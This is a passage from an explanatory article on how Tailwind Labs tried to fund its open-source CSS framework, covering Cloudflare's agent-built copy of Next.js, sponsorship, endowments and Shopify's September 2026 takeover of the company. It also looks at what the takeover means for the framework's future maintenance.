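Hosting is a stronger business for companies whose frameworks need it. A site built with Next.js often needs servers to run its code for every visitor, and Vercel charges for those servers. Tailwind CSS produces a stylesheet before the site goes live, and any web host can deliver that file, so Tailwind Labs doesn't need to run anything for the site.

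### Cloudflare copies Next.js

Vercel's business seemed especially safe because the company also controlled the framework, Next.js. Next.js built sites in an undocumented format that suited Vercel's servers. Competing hosts had to work out the format, and an update could break their work without warning. Writing a replacement for Next.js would have taken years. Vercel was worth $9 billion in October 2025, according to Gergely Orosz.

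In February, Cloudflare, which competes with Vercel for hosting customers, announced vinext, a rewrite of Next.js that took one week. A Cloudflare engineer, working with a coding agent that ran Claude Opus 4.5, kept the commands Next.js offers developers but rebuilt the behavior behind them on Vite, a more general toolkit. Developers could put a site built with vinext on Cloudflare's servers with a single command. In Cloudflare's early tests, vinext prepared sites up to four times as fast as Next.js and sent browsers up to 57% less code.

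The reported cost of $1,100 covers only the AI tokens. A week of an engineer's work adds about $5,300 at the $275,000 a year that Tailwind Labs had advertised, for a total near $6,400. That is still a small sum for a copy of a framework that had taken ten years to build.

The copy, vinext, supported 94% of the Next.js commands in about 67,000 lines of code, compared with 194,000 in the core of the original. It did not have to support old versions, and Orosz assumed the missing 6% contained difficult special cases. Cloudflare said customers were "running it in production", but its example was a test version of a US government site, CIO.gov. Much further down in its announcement, Cloudflare described vinext as experimental and untested with meaningful traffic. Guillermo Rauch of Vercel attacked its security, and Orosz agreed that it was not ready for serious use.

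Cloudflare's engineer had an unusual advantage because Next.js has a large public collection of automated tests. An agent can write code, run the tests, and correct the code until they pass. Orosz suggests that companies keep their best tests private, as the makers of the database SQLite do. Keeping tests private would hardly protect Tailwind CSS, because its documentation states exactly what each class should do and anyone could write new tests from it.

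The rewrite is a bigger threat to open core than to hosting. A competitor with an agent can copy a paid feature if people can see how it behaves, but it can't copy a worldwide network of servers in a week. Cloudflare wanted the copy so that it could sell more hosting. This fits Buytaert's distinction between code that anyone can specify and work that somebody has to keep doing. Still, Vercel lost some of the benefit of owning Next.js, since developers could now keep the features they liked and move to another host. Cloudflare supplied a free skill with instructions for a customer's agent to make the move.

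Orosz thought AI would also make it cheap for Cloudflare to keep up with changes to Next.js, but he doubted that the rewrite alone would make Cloudflare a strong competitor in Next.js hosting.

### Company contracts and endowments

Larger contracts were the option closest to what Tailwind Labs already did. Walling suggested charging customers $35,000 a year or more if they insist on a formal purchasing process. His email company, Drip, had relied on Sidekiq, a tool that runs background tasks for websites, and he had wanted to pay its creator more than the roughly $1,000 it cost. He valued quick support when something broke on a Saturday, and he wanted to be sure the tool would survive.

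Wathan said the partner program was doing "quite a bit of that now", and compared a sponsorship to an insurance policy. But Tailwind CSS is less urgent to insure than Sidekiq. A company like Drip may stop sending its customers' email the day Sidekiq fails, whereas existing websites would look the same if Tailwind's maintainers quit. Problems would come later, when developers needed a bug fixed or wanted to use a new browser feature, so a company can put off paying for a long time. Contracts of this size also take sales work, and Tailwind Labs had about five people.

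An endowment relies on donors instead of customers. It invests their contributions and spends only part of the returns each year, as many university endowments do. In February, the Open Source Endowment, chaired by Konstantin Vinogradov, was developing this model. Amanda Brock of OpenUK proposed combining money from businesses, governments and charities in a central fund for each country.

Endowments suit software that many people depend on but few have heard of. Paul pointed out that many critical projects have no company behind them and no time for marketing. Tailwind CSS had dozens of corporate sponsors by then, so a fund that gave money where it was most needed would probably choose other projects. An endowment also needs a lot of capital relative to the income it provides.

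### What was earning money by August

Tailwind Labs' original team cost an estimated $1.5 million a year or slightly more. The table shows what each source of income would have to bring in to cover that cost. The price of a documentation request, the 20% sales commission and the endowment's 4% annual spending are assumptions.

| Source of income | Needed for $1.5 million a year | At Tailwind Labs by August 2026 |
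|---|---|---|
| Company sponsorships | 25 partners at $60,000 | Covering expenses in March |
| ui.sh | 12,500 personal or 5,000 commercial licenses | Some income, amount unpublished |
| Payment per documentation request | 150 million requests at 1 cent | Proposal |
| Commission deal with an AI assistant | About 6,300 Tailwind Plus sales at $299 | Proposal |
| Open core | A paid feature that is hard to copy | Proposal |
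| Hosting | A service that needs servers | Proposal |
| Endowment | $37.5 million invested | Proposal |

Tailwind Labs was also still selling Tailwind Plus. Other companies had long funded their software through open core and hosting, and Uno Platform was selling access for agents through MCP. But only sponsorship had clearly changed Tailwind Labs' finances. The first ui.sh customers had bought annual licenses around March, so none had yet had to decide whether to renew.

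## September 2026: Shopify takes over Tailwind Labs

On September 9, 2026, before the first ui.sh licenses came up for renewal, Wathan announced that Tailwind Labs was joining Shopify, which sells software for running shops. His team would keep leading Tailwind CSS and the company's other open-source projects with Shopify's support, and the code would "always be MIT-licensed". Existing users would keep access to Tailwind Plus and ui.sh, but Tailwind Labs stopped selling both products to new customers.

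### Price, people and sponsors

Wathan described the deal only as "joining" Shopify, while BetaKit called it an acquisition. BetaKit reported that the companies had not disclosed the financial terms, and quoted nobody from Shopify. BetaKit's majority owner is the family office of two former Shopify leaders.

Wathan also didn't say how many were moving. He had told Pragmatic AI earlier in the year that the company had about five people, so the number was probably small.

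Wathan did not mention the partner program, although the menu above his announcement still linked to it. Companies that paid for publicity could still get it after the takeover, but those that paid to keep Tailwind maintained had less reason to continue, because Shopify was now paying for that. He said the team would no longer try to grow the business around Tailwind, which could mean either keeping the existing sponsors or letting the program end.

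Shopify had been one of those sponsors. Tailwind Labs listed it as a partner by June.

### The end of Tailwind Plus and ui.sh

Closing the products may not have cost much. If the 80% fall in revenue referred only to product sales, those sales were about $131,000 a month at the end of 2025. If they then kept falling by $15,000 a month, by the end of August they would have been

**$131,000 – 8 × $15,000 = $11,000 a month**

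A straight-line projection probably exaggerates the fall in sales, since some people bought licenses in January to help the company, and declining sales often level off. Still, a few tens of thousands of dollars a month would have mattered to Tailwind Labs but hardly to Shopify.

ui.sh was only about six months old, and Wathan gave no figures for it when he closed it. Sahan had predicted that better models would make its design rules unnecessary. At least one customer thought this had already happened, writing in an online discussion of the takeover that ui.sh had been great in April, until the models improved.

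Wathan promised that Tailwind Plus customers would keep their access, but he said nothing about the later additions their licenses covered. There were no new buyers whose payments could fund those additions.

### Why sell when sponsors covered the expenses?

On March 24, in the Startups For the Rest of Us podcast episode *Talking Tailwind CSS and Founder Fitness* (2026), Wathan said that sponsorships alone covered the company's expenses. Unless many sponsors left after that, the company probably wasn't about to run out of money when he announced the takeover 24 weeks later.

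Wathan gave mostly technical reasons. He wrote that "deep down" he had always wanted to develop the framework "in service of a real product", where his team would run into the same problems as its users. Shopify has several such products. Merchants design storefronts and manage stock and orders in an administration area, while their customers use a checkout and a shopping app. Shopify is also experimenting with "agentic commerce", in which AI agents shop on people's behalf, and Wathan wanted to work on interfaces for it. He added that entrepreneurship had changed his life and that he believed in Shopify's mission to help more people start businesses.

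The wish for a real product fits Tailwind's history. The framework began as styles for Wathan's own applications, but once he was selling templates, he mostly designed pages for imaginary companies.

But he also wanted stability, and sponsorship offered less of it than the March statement suggests. Mensching expected the new support to fade within a year or two, which would mean between January 2027 and January 2028. Still, the sponsors' money probably helped Wathan negotiate, because in January a buyer would have been dealing with a company that expected to start losing money within months.

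Wathan was also less driven to build another business. He told Pragmatic AI that he no longer needed a big success as he had when he was younger. With three young children and a fourth on the way, he said, he had no energy to stay up late learning new things. He had long been doing work he already knew how to do, which he said "does get old", and AI had made him more curious than he had been in years. At Shopify, he could pursue that interest without needing to find something to sell.

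The sale therefore looks voluntary. Sponsors had solved the immediate problem but not the longer-term one, and the replacement product faced the same threats as the old one.

### From a source of sales to a cost

Tailwind Labs had once advertised engineering jobs at $275,000 a year. At that salary, five people would cost $1,375,000 a year. To earn this from $299 licenses, the company would need about 4,600 new customers every year. If one in 2,000 documentation visits led to a sale, as in the invented example earlier, that would take 9.2 million visits a year.

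Shopify doesn't need those visits. It can justify the same expense if Tailwind's team saves enough of its own developers' time. Suppose 1,000 of them work with Tailwind and also cost $275,000 each. The five salaries are then 0.5% of what Shopify spends on those developers, so the team pays for itself if it saves each of them

**0.5% × 40 hours = 12 minutes a week**

Shopify could already use the existing framework for free, so any saving has to come from improvements, quicker fixes, and protection against the project being abandoned. It could also have stayed a sponsor. At January's list price, a Partner paid $60,000 a year, about 4% of the cost of five engineers. Shopify presumably wanted more from the team than a sponsor gets, such as help with its own storefronts. Wathan did not say how the team would divide its time between the storefronts and the framework.

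The change also removes his main objection to publishing the documentation for AI models. The company has stopped selling, so a file like quantizor's could no longer reduce its sales. Shopify would even benefit if the file helped coding agents write better Tailwind code for its developers. Somebody would still have to review and maintain the file.

All of the funding now comes from Shopify and would end at once if Shopify lost interest. In early 2026, the loss of one $60,000 partner would have cut Tailwind Labs' sponsorship income by less than 3%, assuming all 70 companies paid the list price. But the sponsors were not entirely independent of each other, since many had joined during the same week of publicity and might have left when people forgot about it.

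### What the MIT license protects

Existing versions of Tailwind CSS will stay free to copy and change, whatever Shopify does. But the MIT license does not require a project's owner to release later versions on the same terms. Users have Wathan's promise about those versions, but a company can break a promise made in a blog post more easily than it can withdraw a license.

Suppose in 2029 Shopify moves the team to other work and nobody answers bug reports. Outside developers could copy the code, fix the bugs and release their own version, called a fork. "px-4" would mean the same thing in the fork, so nobody would have to restyle a website.

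The group's first difficulty would be the name. Only the people who control the "tailwindcss" package on npm can publish new versions of it, so every existing project would keep downloading the old package until a developer switched it to the fork. Coding agents would probably keep choosing the old package too. The group might also be unable to call its version Tailwind, because the MIT license doesn't explicitly permit using a project's name and Tailwind Labs has a separate trademark policy.

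The license doesn't provide maintainers either. The fork's developers would have to decide which features to accept and find a way to support themselves, while the people who knew the code best would be working for Shopify. Tailwind's former sponsors might fund the fork, but they would first have to hear about it and trust its developers. At January's list prices, their sponsorships came to $196,000 a month, enough for eight engineers at $275,000 a year each.

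None of this applies to Tailwind Plus, which Tailwind Labs sold under its own commercial terms. Nobody can fork the collection and offer it to the public if Shopify stops maintaining it.

### Relief and worry

Front-End Fire's *Tailwind Has a New Home* (2026), the notes to a web-development podcast, called the takeover "good news for everyone". The team no longer had to worry about supporting itself, and everybody else could keep using the framework for free.

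People whose products depend on Tailwind were more guarded. Realmac Software makes Elements, a website builder that supports Tailwind. In a discussion on its forum, *Tailwind has been acquired by Shopify*, one person wasn't sure whether Shopify had bought the company at all. Another, who seems to work on Elements, hoped for long-term support but thought the announcement raised "more questions than answers". They also reassured customers that Elements wasn't tied to Tailwind and could add support for something better.

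Some users expected the team to shift its attention to Shopify's products. One said that basic problems from 2021 or earlier remained unsolved in Headless UI, Tailwind Labs' free library of unstyled components. The user thought the company had neglected the library because it existed mainly to support the paid templates, and that Tailwind CSS could now end up in the same position at Shopify.

Rob Walling told Wathan on Startups for the Rest of Us that his company Drip had once adopted an interface framework released by Twitter, and that two years later nobody was maintaining it. Walling was explaining why companies should pay for the tools they rely on, but his story also shows that a large owner doesn't guarantee maintenance.

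Shopify recently decided to drop React Native, an open-source framework that lets developers build iPhone and Android apps from mostly shared code. *Native is now the future of mobile at Shopify* (Shopify, 2026) explains that the company is returning to Swift and Kotlin, the platforms' own programming languages, partly because coding agents changed what building mobile apps costs. By similar reasoning, Shopify may get less out of Tailwind if agents can write and maintain ordinary CSS cheaply. But abandoning Tailwind would be more awkward, because Shopify did not employ React Native's main developers, and it has encouraged its customers to use Tailwind as well as using it internally.

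Work done for one company can also help other users. Wathan and Malfait write in *Tailwind CSS v4.3* that many of the improvements in version 4.2 came from work with Netflix and Vercel through the partner program. They included new utility classes for "logical" properties, which describe the start and end of a line instead of its left and right, so a developer can build one page that works in both English and Arabic. Any multinational shop needs this too. Shopify's merchants will probably ask for many features that other websites can use, but features that no shop needs are more likely to be delayed.

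### Nuxt, Bun and Tailwind

Front-End Fire described the deal as the latest in a run of open-source "acquihires", purchases made mainly to hire a company's staff. Two earlier deals involved the website toolkit Nuxt and the JavaScript tool Bun. Tailwind's paid products closed on the day of the announcement, which fits the description of an acquihire.

| Team | Buyer | Announced | Stated terms | Buyer's connection to the project |
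|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuxtLabs | Vercel | July 2025 | No price, MIT license kept | Sells hosting for websites, including those built with Nuxt |
| Bun | Anthropic | December 2025 | No price, MIT license kept | Runs its coding agent, Claude Code, on Bun |
| Tailwind Labs | Shopify | September 2026 | No price, MIT license kept | Builds its own products with Tailwind CSS |

Vercel and Anthropic both sell AI tools that write code. Shopify offers merchants AI-assisted store design, but its main business is software for shops. So the company that took over Tailwind was a user of its framework, not one of the AI companies that developers had said were indebted to it.

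Anthropic has the most urgent reason to maintain what it bought, because a serious fault in Bun can stop Claude Code from working. Wathan called Tailwind a "very important" part of Shopify's technology, after visibly crossing out "load-bearing". "Load-bearing" would have been too strong, because Shopify could cut the team without immediate damage to its business. Vercel's position is closer to Anthropic's, since a better Nuxt can bring it hosting customers.

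Nuxt's team made its paid component collection free after Vercel bought the company, whereas Tailwind Labs kept Tailwind Plus only for people who had already paid. As of December 2026, other developers can get a ready-made Tailwind pricing table from shadcn/ui or a coding agent for less than Tailwind Plus used to cost.

### The project since the takeover

Tailwind's team has kept fixing the framework. Releasebot's *Tailwind Release Notes* (2026) lists version 4.3.5 on November 6, 58 days after the announcement. This version speeds up projects that define thousands of variants (prefixes like "md:"). It also fixes problems with loading the software and detecting files, and a bug in mixing two colors that could crash the program or produce the wrong color.

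Volunteers often leave obscure faults like these unfixed for years, so the release is a good sign for maintenance, but it shows less about new development. Version 4.3 came out before the takeover, and in early November the team was still issuing fixes for it and had not made a new feature release under Shopify.

Two months is a short time to judge by, particularly for a mature framework. The team also hasn't always announced new features promptly. Wathan and Malfait forgot to write about version 4.2 when they released it, and later covered it in the announcement of 4.3.
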